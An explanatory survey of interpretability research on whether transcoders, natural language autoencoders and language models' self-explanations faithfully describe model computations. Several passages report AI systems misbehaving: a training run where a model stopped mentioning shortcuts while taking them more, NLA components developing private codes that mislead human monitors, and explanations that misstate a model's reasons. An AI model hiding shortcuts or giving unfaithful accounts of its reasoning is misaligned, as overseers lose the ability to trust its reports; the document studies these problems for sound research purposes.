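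### A perfect score for the wrong steps

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can reproduce a model exactly and still misrepresent how it works. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this with a tiny hand-designed model that takes four true-or-false inputs, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. The first layer computes whether *a* differs from *b* and whether *c* differs from *d*, and the second layer computes whether both are true.

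The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reproduced both layers perfectly without using any latents in the second. Its first-layer latents recognised combinations of the four inputs and supplied the final answer directly. A graph made from this CLT would have no errors, so it would get perfect completeness and replacement scores. However, it would show one step where the model takes two.

The sparsity penalty encourages such shortcuts because activating another latent increases the penalty much more than letting an active latent contribute to a later layer. The shortcuts are unusually easy in the tiny model because it has only 16 possible inputs, and the evidence from real language models is less direct.

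Ameisen and colleagues recognise the risk in one of their examples. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a path through seven "Copenhagen" latents, while the cross-layer transcoder replaced them all with latents in layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it hides a process in which "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" latents seem to strengthen one another over several layers. If the model works that way, the simplification makes the graph less faithful in a way that the sufficiency scores don't measure.

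### Understanding as a short proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, judge an explanation by what it helps people prove about a model's performance. Anyone can establish a model's accuracy by running it on every possible input, but someone who understands the model should be able to guarantee its accuracy with much less work.

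Their proofs have two parts. One is a calculation *C* that takes a model's weights and returns a number. The other is a mathematical argument that, for every model *M* of the same design,

*C*(*M*) ≤ accuracy of *M*

The number is therefore a guaranteed minimum, or bound. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation, and the bound's tightness by dividing the bound by the true accuracy. A good explanation should give a short proof with a tight bound.

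Researchers trained 151 small transformers from different random starting points to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer with one attention head and no MLP, and their average accuracy was 99.92 per cent. The head attends about 3.4 times as strongly to a number as to the next one down, then copies the number it attends to most.

The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies that use this explanation to different degrees. The table gives three of them.

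| Strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat small numbers as a group | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The middle strategy relies on a theorem about this kind of transformer. It can show that the model is right about 10, 50, 20, 30 by checking only related inputs such as 10, 50, 10, 30 and 20, 50, 20, 30. This makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the bound by less than 5 points. The last strategy also uses the fact that numbers well below the largest get little attention, so it assumes the worst about all of them instead of checking each one. This makes the proof about 16 times shorter again but lowers the bound by another 25 points.

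More faithful explanations also tended to come with tighter bounds. Some of the short proofs treat attention as if it depended only on the size of each number. Proofs of the same length gave tighter bounds for models where this was more accurate. The relationship was only moderate, and it explained 41 per cent of the variation for the proof strategy where it was clearest.

A loose bound may be the result of clumsy mathematics rather than a bad explanation. Without one technique for bounding a sum, the guarantee falls from 70.2 per cent to 34.9 per cent, although the number of operations is about the same. This trade-off curve, like those for decision trees, therefore depends partly on the skill of the researchers who produced it.

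### Errors that compound

The main obstacle to proofs about larger models is the part of the model that the explanation leaves out, which looks like noise. Gross and colleagues tried simplifying each of the weight matrices that determine attention in a one-layer model. Each simplification caused only a small error, but they had no short proof that the errors wouldn't reinforce one another. Assuming the worst case made the possible error orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee was useless.

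*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to build such proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that uses one set of latents to reconstruct many layers at once. The error bound grows from layer to layer:

error bound after a layer = *K* × (error bound before it) + new error

*K* is the largest factor by which the layer could amplify a difference in its input. If *K* were 3 in each of ten layers, the bound would allow an error in the first to grow 59,049-fold, even if real errors mostly cancelled out. On small models that write children's stories, the method gave meaningful bounds for single MLP layers but not for a whole model.

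Part of the new error arises when several latents affect the same neuron, so the researchers added a training penalty that encourages one latent to dominate at each neuron. When they kept only the dominant latents in one layer, a crosscoder trained with a moderate penalty retained 63 per cent of the loss it recovered with all its latents, compared with 10 per cent for an ordinary crosscoder. Training can evidently make explanations easier to use in proofs, though this is still far from a guarantee about a commercial model.

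Gross and colleagues suggest using arguments about how errors typically combine instead of proofs. These arguments might scale better, but they would not provide the certainty of a proof.

### Graphs and proofs as measurements

| | Attribution graph | Compact proof |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | One prompt | Every input to a task |
| Measure of simplicity | Nodes, or steps in a path | Arithmetic operations |
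| Measure of fidelity | Share of influence that avoids errors | Guaranteed accuracy as a share of true accuracy |
| Unexplained parts | Keep their actual values | Take their worst possible values |
| Models studied | Up to Claude 3.5 Haiku | One-layer transformers |

Graphs and proofs differ most in how they treat the parts of the computation they don't explain. A graph includes the CLT's errors at exactly the size needed to give the right output, so a poor explanation can still accompany a correct prediction. A proof has no such correction, so a wrong explanation may make its bound useless but can't make it false. The shortcut in the model with four true-or-false inputs could earn a perfect replacement score, but misunderstanding the number-picking model could not raise its guaranteed accuracy above its real accuracy.

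Running the model on every input gives the tightest bound without explaining anything, so a tight bound alone does not show that an explanation is faithful. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), compact proofs directly optimise both accuracy and simplicity, and their value as a measurement depends on reporting the two together. The number of operations is also a poor guide to human understanding, since nobody could follow two million of them by hand, but the idea behind them, "attend to the largest number and copy it", fits in a sentence.

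The two methods have also worked best on different parts of a transformer. Circuit tracing explains the MLPs and takes attention as given, while the number-picking models have no MLPs and rely almost entirely on attention. An attribution graph for one of these models would show the largest number being copied to the output, but not why the model selected it.

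## Can a model's internal states be put into words faithfully?

Reading an attribution graph or a list of latents takes training and time. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026), by Anthropic researchers, introduces the natural language autoencoder (NLA), a method that describes a language model's activations in ordinary sentences. The descriptions are easy to read, but many of the specific claims in them are false.

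### From activation to text and back

An NLA consists of two language models, a verbaliser and a reconstructor, both adapted from copies of the target model. The verbaliser describes an activation *h* from the target. It receives a fixed prompt asking for a description, with *h* inserted where the numbers for one word would normally go, and writes a few short passages, *z*. The reconstructor is a copy of the target that stops at the layer *h* came from. It outputs an estimate of *h*, AR(*z*), from *z* alone.

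Training minimises the average of

‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖²

which is the squared distance between the two activations. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with −‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖² as its basic reward. In the open-model version, it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to a closer reconstruction more likely.

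Nobody can look up what an activation means, so there are no correct descriptions to train on. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), therefore counts an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction of the activation. Reconstruction scores for SAEs rest on similar reasoning. The reconstructor receives only the text, so if its output is close to the original activation, the text must contain information about that activation.

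But the text doesn't have to be true, or even readable. In some early runs it turned into gibberish while the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues now begin with a "warm start", in which Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and guesses what a language model might be thinking at the end of each. Both halves of the NLA train on these guesses. During reinforcement learning, a penalty keeps the verbaliser's writing close to where it started, so the readable English comes mostly from imitating Claude.

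The usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that does no better than always guessing the average activation. The warm start alone typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

### The developers' own checks

In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, before the model had written its rhyme, the NLA's description repeatedly mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed every "rabbit" to "mouse", along with related words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. This changed the rhyme to "mouse" or "house" about half the time, which is good evidence that the description had picked up something the model was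 using. However, replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction didn't change the rhyme.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used five tests with known answers, such as whether a description reveals a user's occupation. Scores improved as FVE rose during training, though one score rose only from 83 to 86 per cent. FVE predicted scores poorly across models. The NLA for Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE of the three but did best on four of the five tests.

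A smaller Claude model checked each claim against the text the target had been reading. Claims about the theme were right 64 per cent of the time, claims about named entities 28 per cent and claims about details 24 per cent, according to figures quoted in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026). False claims were usually related to the text's subject. For a text about Korean historical records, for instance, the NLA named a real Korean chronicle that the text didn't mention.

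On average, deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy for judging single claims. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. The overall rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

The developers acknowledge these problems and advise looking for recurring themes, giving little weight to single claims, and confirming anything important by another method. They also warn that the verbaliser, as a full language model, could infer things that the activation doesn't contain. False claims about the model's reasoning are much harder to catch than false claims about the original text, which can be checked against the text itself.

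### Changing one claim at a time

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, examined how much the reconstruction depends on each claim. If a description says that a lecture took place in Berlin, the test changes "Berlin" to "Madrid", leaves everything else alone and runs the reconstructor again. The grounding of a claim *c* is

score(*z*) − score(*z* with *c* changed)

and the claim counts as grounded if this fall exceeds a threshold. The score is 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match in direction.

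Descriptions from a publicly released NLA for the open model Qwen-2.5-7B scored 0.84, but only 2.1 per cent of 1,517 specific claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05. The figure was 4.2 per cent at 0.02 and 1.6 per cent at 0.10.

This works only if the edits are very small. Dingeto first tried a language model that got nearly a third of its edits wrong, mostly by also rewriting the surrounding words, and these errors made grounding look about seven times as common. The reported figures use edits from another model, 99.3 per cent of which were valid.

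Dingeto calls the 2 per cent a lower bound, because the reconstruction score is not very sensitive. In a related control, the score detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 per cent of the time. If the audit missed grounded claims at the same rate, the true figure would be about 7.5 per cent, which is still low. Descriptions also tend to repeat facts, so when one mention is changed, another may still supply the same information, as *x*₂ did for *x*₁ in the three-input model. The rabbit experiment avoided this problem by changing every mention.

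Larger changes to the descriptions show where the score comes from.

| Change to the description | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.70 |
| Shuffle the words | 0.32 |
| Hide the content words | 0.04 |

The reconstructor depends on the content words, but mostly for the general subject, partly because this activation seems to hold few specifics. Simple linear probes, which try to read facts directly from the activation, recovered specific facts only about a third as well as the gist. The verbaliser still writes specifics, and training does little to discourage invented ones that don't affect the reconstruction.

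Zhang and Turner showed how little truth a good score requires. They trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B in the same way, except that for one of them Claude's warm-start guesses were deliberately false. That NLA finished with an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for the ordinary one. A Claude model judged only 0.7 per cent of its claims to be true of the text, compared with 7.6 per cent for the ordinary NLA. (Zhang and Turner call such claims "plausible", but they mean accurate rather than convincing.)

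One likely reason is that even the false guesses usually included the correct last word of the text. When Zhang and Turner trained an NLA using only the passage about the last word, it reached an FVE of 0.67. The ordinary NLA's accuracy also fell during reinforcement learning, from 21 to 7.6 per cent, while its reconstructions improved. Accuracy had stayed flat for the Claude NLAs, so this decline may be specific to small models or small training sets.

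### False words that work as a code

Dingeto found a different failure in a setting where every fact was known. He trained small language models on stories made from a template with slots for a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. The activation came from a point after the first three slots and before the last two, so it could not contain the activity or the ending.

In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass and later juggles and finds a bead. The NLA's description scored 0.94, although only the name was right.

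| Claim in the description | True? | Fall in score when changed |
|---|---|---|
| Her name is Mia | Yes | 0.01 |
| She is at the market | No | 0.10 |
| She is carrying a mirror | No | 0.11 |
| She goes on to paint | No | 0.14 |
| She finds a shell | No | 0.00 |

The reconstructor relied on "market", "mirror" and "paint", all of which were false. The two halves of the NLA had developed a private code in which these words stood for something else. "Paint" is the clearest case, because the activation didn't encode Mia's next activity. Codes like this appeared in all five runs with standard training.

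To confirm that the code was private, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never seen this verbaliser's descriptions. In the slots that carried codes, the share of grounded claims fell from 53–89 per cent to 8–23 per cent. True claims stayed grounded, so a generally weaker reconstructor doesn't explain the drop.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their passages and translating them into French. The scores barely fell, and they concluded that there was little sign of a code. This result is reasonable evidence against codes that depend on exact wording or order. But a good paraphrase of "at the market" still places Mia at a market, so a code like the one in the stories could survive paraphrasing.

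No reconstruction score can rule out such a code, as Denamganaï (2026) proves in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*. Suppose a verbaliser swaps "forest" and "market" wherever they occur, and its reconstructor swaps them back before reading. If σ is the swap and AV is the original verbaliser, then

(AR ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ AV) = AR ∘ AV

The reconstructions and every score based on them are unchanged, but the descriptions would now mislead a human reader.

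Denamganaï also swapped reconstructors on two released NLAs. For Qwen2.5-7B, another NLA's reconstructor used the descriptions to tell true accounts of a conversation from false ones at least as well as the original reconstructor did. For Google's Gemma-3-12B, the original did somewhat better. Some released NLAs may therefore use private conventions, but these don't seem to be the main reason the descriptions are unreliable.

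### Training the model to keep facts readable

Dingeto first tried rewarding the verbaliser for grounded claims. The reward went up, but only because the verbaliser had rearranged its sentences, and the audit found no improvement. His proposed remedy, RECAP, changes the target model instead. During the target's training, simple linear predictors try to read chosen facts from its activations, and the target learns to make this easier. The training loss becomes

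language-modelling loss + *w* × the predictors' loss

where *w* sets how much the chosen facts count.

This worked almost perfectly on the made-up stories. It raised the language-modelling loss by only 0.001 nats (the standard unit of this loss). New NLAs trained on these models output nearly all the chosen facts correctly, and the private codes disappeared.

The results were less complete on Pythia-160M, a small model trained on real text. The facts were mainly about whether each of a set of common words had appeared in the previous 64 tokens. With 64 words, the loss rose by 0.010 nats, equivalent to a fall of about 1 per cent in the typical probability of the correct next token. The uncertainty range for this rise included zero. With 512 words, the loss rose by 0.14 to 0.20 nats, equivalent to a fall of 13 to 18 per cent in that probability.

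Separate probes could then detect the 64 words with an AUC (the chance of ranking a word that was present above one that wasn't) of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 for the ordinary model. A new NLA did much worse than the probes. Of the words it stated, 44 per cent had appeared, up from 6 per cent without RECAP. At the same recall, a probe was right about 80 per cent of the time, so the activation contained information that the verbaliser did not express. The reconstructor still relied on many false words.

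Dingeto therefore recommends checking an NLA's claims with a probe. In one test, an adversary replaced true words with false ones chosen to keep the reconstruction score high. The probe still separated true from false with an AUC of 0.95 on the RECAP model, but did no better than chance on the ordinary model.

The protection covers only facts that someone chose in advance. On words outside that set, the RECAP model had no advantage. This seriously limits its use to an auditor looking for a hidden motive, who doesn't know which facts to choose. When training continued without the predictors, most of the gain in readability disappeared within 250 steps. Changing the chosen facts inside the activation barely affected the model's behaviour, so a fact can be easy to read without influencing the model's answer. RECAP gives up some performance for transparency, much as weight-sparse training does,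 but it requires far less compute and makes far less of the model transparent.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (October 2026) raises an objection that would remain even if every claim about the text were true. In its example, the description of a model deciding to soften bad news also includes words that activate the state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately". Those words alone may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. If so, the score would be the same even if the claim about softening bad news were false or missing.

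Another example uses the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but only the first phrase tells a reader how the model got from Dallas to Austin. Both phrases work equally well for a reconstructor that needs only "Texas". The paper contrasts this with an experiment on attribution graphs, in which researchers replaced the model's Texas feature with one for California and the model answered "Sacramento". That test could have exposed a wrong account of the feature's role.

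The paper applies the same argument to the developers' evidence. They deleted only claims about the text, so the deletion test doesn't support claims about what a state does. The NLAs also suggested that Claude suspected a test in 26 per cent of problems in a coding benchmark and in under 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. This measure changed as expected when the developers made prompts more realistic. The paper accepts that some internal state differs between tests and real use, but points out that the state might represent how artificial a prompt sounds rather than a belief about being tested.

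Its conclusion overstates the point by calling the reconstruction score "completely insensitive" to claims about what a state does, since the paper itself acknowledges that such a claim improves the score whenever it moves the reconstruction closer to the original. The design of an NLA does support a weaker version. The reconstructor stops at the layer being explained, and the score compares activations only at that layer, so it doesn't measure what later layers do with the activation.

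The proposed solution is to report claims about a state's role separately, as hypotheses. To test one, a researcher would edit the claim and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score gives the claim no support. If it does, the researcher can use the difference to steer the model, as in the rabbit experiment, and check whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts. Even then, the result can be inconclusive. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, the model's choices changed too, but the edit might have acted as a new instruction rather than revealed an existing belief.

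Denamganaï tested how well NLA descriptions help a model identify a true account of a conversation. For each conversation, a language model wrote one true account and eight similar accounts with one or two false claims. Another model then had to pick the true one. Its gain from each kind of evidence was measured on a scale from its score with mismatched evidence (0) to a perfect score (100 per cent). The gain from NLA descriptions was 12 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25 per cent for Gemma-3-12B, compared with 92 to 100 per cent from the transcript. Descriptions were much more useful for identifying which conversation an account came from, with gains of 58 to 74 per cent for Qwen.

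These lineups concern facts in the text, so they don't directly test claims about a state's role. Another experiment came closer by examining whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer. A linear probe could detect this from the activation, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint.

### Better tests and better training

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) respond to such criticisms by building tests with known answers and then trying to improve the NLAs. They used Qwen3-8B as the target model.

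In one encouraging result, Qwen guessed a book's date, a blogger's age and a student's native language better from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. This held for almost all of the 32 wordings tested. The descriptions can therefore bring out knowledge that a model has but doesn't report when asked.

They also tested whether the NLA's description showed why Qwen got a question wrong. They gave Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with a square marking the correct answer, then one with the square marking a wrong answer. If Qwen chose the marked answer but answered correctly once the square was removed, the square had misled it. If it gave the same wrong answer either way, the error had another cause. A judge then used the NLA's description to try to distinguish the two cases.

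Scores on this test stopped improving after the first 100 rounds of training, and none of the changes to the NLA helped. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. That could be right for their task, but Denamganaï's probe found the effect of a hint in the activations of two other models, so the verbaliser may also be part of the problem.

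Their improved NLA reads 28 layers instead of one, along with a summary of earlier activations. Its training ends with 50 rounds in which a judge rewards true claims about the text and penalises false ones. It beat the standard NLA on most tests, and those final rounds made its claims substantially more accurate. However, when they applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. For a notice about a Korean-language event, the standard NLA's description named two unrelated universities, while the NLA trained for accuracy throughout described an "academic event or presentation announcement", probably at a university.

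Scores on every test improved during the first 100 rounds of standard reinforcement learning, but not all kept improving up to round 500. Descriptions became less likely to reveal a book's period or a plausible method for solving a maths problem, even though the reconstructions were still getting better. The descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, so they couldn't include everything. Bazzani and Mossing think details useful to an auditor may be replaced by details more useful to the reconstructor.

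A description can help the reconstructor by quoting the original text. An experimental version that read 12 neighbouring activations copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. A reconstructor that saw only the last 12 tokens of the text, and no description, reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for this NLA. Repeating what the model has just read can therefore produce a fairly high score.

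### Why fluent text is hard to judge

As the bank's decision tree grows from 4 leaves to 64, it becomes more faithful and visibly harder to read. With an NLA, however, a false description can read as smoothly as a true one, because the fluency comes from the warm start and the penalty on changes in style. Zhang and Turner's two NLAs produced English that was about equally readable and had nearly the same FVE, although one made about ten times as many accurate claims as the other.

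There seems to be a trade-off between specificity and accuracy. The Opus 4.6 NLA was far more accurate about themes than about details, and rewarding accuracy throughout training made descriptions vaguer. At the extreme, Denamganaï notes that "the model is processing text" is true of every activation. That description is readable and true, but it explains nothing. A score for NLAs would therefore need to measure how much a description says as well as how much of it is true.

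Even unreliable descriptions can be useful to someone who will check them. Anthropic gave an AI auditor a model with an implanted hidden motive, but not the data used to implant it. The auditor found the motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with an NLA, and in under 3 per cent with other tools. An auditor can follow up a false lead and discard it, but someone who reads a single description and has no access to the model cannot check it.

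## Are a language model's explanations of its own answers faithful?

Anyone can get an explanation from a language model by asking for one, without seeing its activations or training another network. If the bank's language model refuses a loan, it can explain the refusal in a clear paragraph about the applicant's debts. This self-explanation could instead list the words that mattered most or describe a change that would have led to approval. The model can write it before the answer, as step-by-step reasoning, or afterwards.

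A language model's explanation is easy to read, because the model learned to write from people, but hard to verify. If a model refuses a loan and cites the applicant's rising debts, the bank can check that the debts rose, but not that the model refused the loan for that reason. *From Plausible to Actionable* argues that genuine introspection is unlikely because a model produces explanations by the same process as its answers, with no separate information about how it reached them. Introspection is still possible, since the activations behind an answer can influence the text that follows.

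### Training for plausibility

*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) argues that the usual way of training language models favours plausibility and may work against fidelity. Models learn from human writing, so their explanations resemble ones a person would give. Many are then trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge the model's responses and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. These people can see whether an explanation is coherent, but not whether it describes how the model reached its answer.

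Their medical example shows how this could go wrong. A model predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy from the number of days since the last appointment, but its explanation attributes the prediction to white blood cell counts and serotonin levels. A doctor would find this more convincing than the true explanation. If human judges did too, RLHF would reward the false one.

This is an argument about incentives, and Agarwal and colleagues don't test it with an experiment. One of their examples is also weaker than they suggest. GPT-3.5 refused to explain how to make napalm and named "produce" and "napalm" as the important words in the request. It then complied with another request that contained "napalm" but added a story about a dead grandmother. They infer that the refusal wasn't based on the chemical. But the word could have been necessary for the refusal without being sufficient, and removing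 it from the original request would have tested whether it was necessary.

They don't think every explanation needs to be faithful. A student who asks for the value of 5! is better served by 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120, even if the model recalled the answer instead of calculating it.

There is now some experimental evidence for the conflict. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models edited an input in a way that should change their own decision. One style of prompt led to smaller edits that agreed better with human reasoning but were less faithful, meaning that they changed the decision less often. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), describes a small training run that put pressure on what a model wrote about taking shortcuts. Mentions of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but signs of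 them in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent.

Training doesn't always have this effect. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested successive versions of the open model Olmo 3 and found signs that its explanations became more faithful during post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions. The effect probably depends on what the training rewards.

### Guessing the answer to a related question

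A faithful explanation should help a reader predict what the model will do in similar cases. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) developed an early test of this for explanations in ordinary language, called counterfactual simulatability. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 answered a question and explained the answer, and a language model then wrote related questions. People used the explanation to infer the model's answer to each related question, skipping any that the explanation didn't settle. Precision is the share of these inferences that matched the model's actual answers.

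GPT-4 said it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in a mostly Muslim country don't often eat pork. A reader would expect it to say the same about pork belly, but it said pork belly wasn't hard to find. The explanation was sensible, but it misled the reader about how the model would answer a similar question.

Precision was about 77 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 81 to 84 per cent for GPT-4 on yes-or-no questions that required several facts. Writing the reasons before the answer had no clear advantage over writing them afterwards. The test could detect bad explanations, since precision fell from 83.4 to 38.2 per cent when the researchers made a model defend an answer it hadn't chosen.

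People also rated the plausibility of four explanations for each question. Within each set of four, the average correlation between plausibility and precision was 0.012, or 0.021 using ranks. Different people's plausibility ratings correlated at 0.388, so Chen and colleagues concluded that noise in the ratings couldn't explain the near-zero correlation. They warned that training models to please people might not make explanations more precise.

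However, the 0.388 describes noise in the plausibility ratings, and precision was noisy too. Each explanation had about ten related questions but settled only about 59 per cent of them, which left about six usable. With six questions each, two explanations that were both truly 80 per cent precise would differ in measured precision by at least 33 points about a quarter of the time. This noise would hide part of any real link, so the true correlation could be higher than the measured one.

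*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) did find a positive correlation between plausibility, as rated by GPT-4o, and a fidelity score based on changing a model's activations. Both results could be right, because it compared a few models, the larger of which tended to give better explanations, while Chen and colleagues compared explanations of the same question. The bank might learn which model generally gives better explanations and still be unable to tell which of that model's explanations to trust.

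### Normalised simulatability gain

Chen and colleagues didn't measure how often people would have guessed correctly without the explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, adds this comparison. It replaces the human readers with language models, called predictors, and works as follows:

1. A model answers a question and explains its answer.
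2. A predictor sees the question, the answer and a slightly different question, and predicts the model's answer to the new question.
3. The predictor tries again with the explanation.
4. The researchers compare both predictions with the model's actual answer.

The normalised simulatability gain is

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.86, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 0.30, which is 30 per cent of the possible improvement. A rise from 0.60 to 0.72 gives the same gain, although it is twice as large in percentage points. A negative gain means the explanations made the predictions worse.

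The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Six datasets contained records about patients, employees, incomes or bank customers, which the researchers turned into short descriptions. The two descriptions in a pair differed in at most two facts, and both came from real records. The seventh dataset, Moral Machines, contained dilemmas about which people a vehicle should spare. Every question had two possible answers.

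The table shows ten of the models, with results averaged over five predictors. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain | All five predictors wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 11.0 | 15.1 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2 | 81.4 | 35.6 | 7.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8 | 70.1 | 17.5 | 12.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0 | 81.1 | 34.9 | 6.2 |
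| GPT-5 nano | 69.5 | 79.5 | 32.8 | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 34.7 | 7.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0 | 79.5 | 26.8 | 8.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 28.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6 | 82.4 | 30.8 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 79.7 | 28.4 | 7.8 |

Every model's explanations helped on average, with gains from 11.0 to 36.5 per cent. The highest gain came from Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. Gains rose steadily with size among the six Qwen 3 models but showed no clear trend among the commercial models. More reasoning before the answer made little difference. The researchers suggest that very small models explain themselves badly and that size stops mattering much beyond a modest level. Companies have since released much stronger models, so the test can't show whether this still holds.

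The subject of the question affected the gain more than the choice among the larger models did. The average gain was 42.8 per cent for diabetes and 6.0 per cent for the moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, explanations from all four Gemma 3 models made the predictors less accurate, and the gain for Gemma 3 12B was −30.4 per cent.

### When every predictor is wrong

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* calls an explanation "highly misleading" if all five predictors get the new question wrong after reading it. This happened in about 5 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

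In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let a vehicle continue and kill four men, or make it swerve and kill four women. It let the vehicle continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, the model made the vehicle swerve and kill the men. A reader who believed the stated principle would have predicted that the model would let the vehicle continue again.

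The overall percentages are harder to interpret, because the definition doesn't require any predictor to have been right before it read the explanation. If all five were going to be wrong anyway, the explanation failed to correct them but didn't necessarily mislead them. The share of explanations that changed five correct predictions into five wrong ones would be a better measure of harm, and it can't be larger than the overall percentage. Some failures also occur because models answer the same question inconsistently, although the researchers found that this accounted for only a minority of the shortfall in accuracy.

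### Self-knowledge or shared opinions?

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, regardless of which model wrote it. To test this, the researchers replaced each self-explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. The table shows the normalised gains for the top three models in each family.

| Family | Model's own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference |
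|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 points |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 points |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 points |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 points |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 points |

In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. In explaining their answers, GPT-5.2 emphasised how recently the employee had joined, while Sonnet mentioned low pay, a junior position, age and education. A new question described someone with more education who had been at the company longer, and GPT-5.2 changed its answer. All five predictors predicted this change after reading GPT-5.2's explanation, but none did after reading Sonnet's.

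The advantage appeared in every family, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* takes it as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. But the outside explanations gave 88 to 95 per cent as much gain as the models' own, so a different model could supply most of the benefit.

The remaining advantage doesn't have to come from introspection. A model that has learned that age matters in heart disease may use age in a diagnosis and mention it in the explanation without observing its own calculations. Another model might weigh age differently, as doctors trained at different hospitals might. The outside models were also explaining their own answers and hadn't studied the other model's past decisions. An outside model that had seen thousands of those decisions might do better, so the experiment doesn't show that the missing information is inaccessible from outside.

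### What the score rewards

The gain depends on which model makes the predictions. Explanations raised accuracy from 65.0 to 76.9 per cent with Qwen3-32B as the predictor, and from 79.4 to 84.2 per cent with Gemini 3 Flash. The difference remains when each gain is divided by the room for improvement, which gives normalised gains of 34 and 23 per cent from these averages. The five predictors still gave broadly similar results for which models explained their own answers best.

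Part of the gain came from predictors less often expecting a change that didn't happen. When a model's answer stayed the same, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 38.8 per cent of the time without the explanation and 20.4 per cent of the time with it. If answers stayed the same in half of the pairs, this correction would account for 9.2 points of its 11.9-point improvement. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* treats such corrections as a benefit of explanations. An explanation may help by showing that the changed fact didn't matter, but a confident explanation could also make any answer seem more settled. That might be one reason outside explanations worked nearly as well. Telling the predictors beforehand how often answers change would help to separate these effects.

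A predictor can also fail to use a good explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models can bypass explanations when they make these predictions. A printout of the model's weights would be completely faithful, but it would probably score badly too. The gain therefore depends on both the explanation's fidelity and how easily the predictor can understand it.

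This may explain why the Qwen 3 models' explanations for users gave higher gains than their reasoning traces, even though the explanations averaged 135 words and the traces 722. By this measure, the simpler text was also more faithful. But the traces may have contained just as much information in a form that was harder for the predictors to use.

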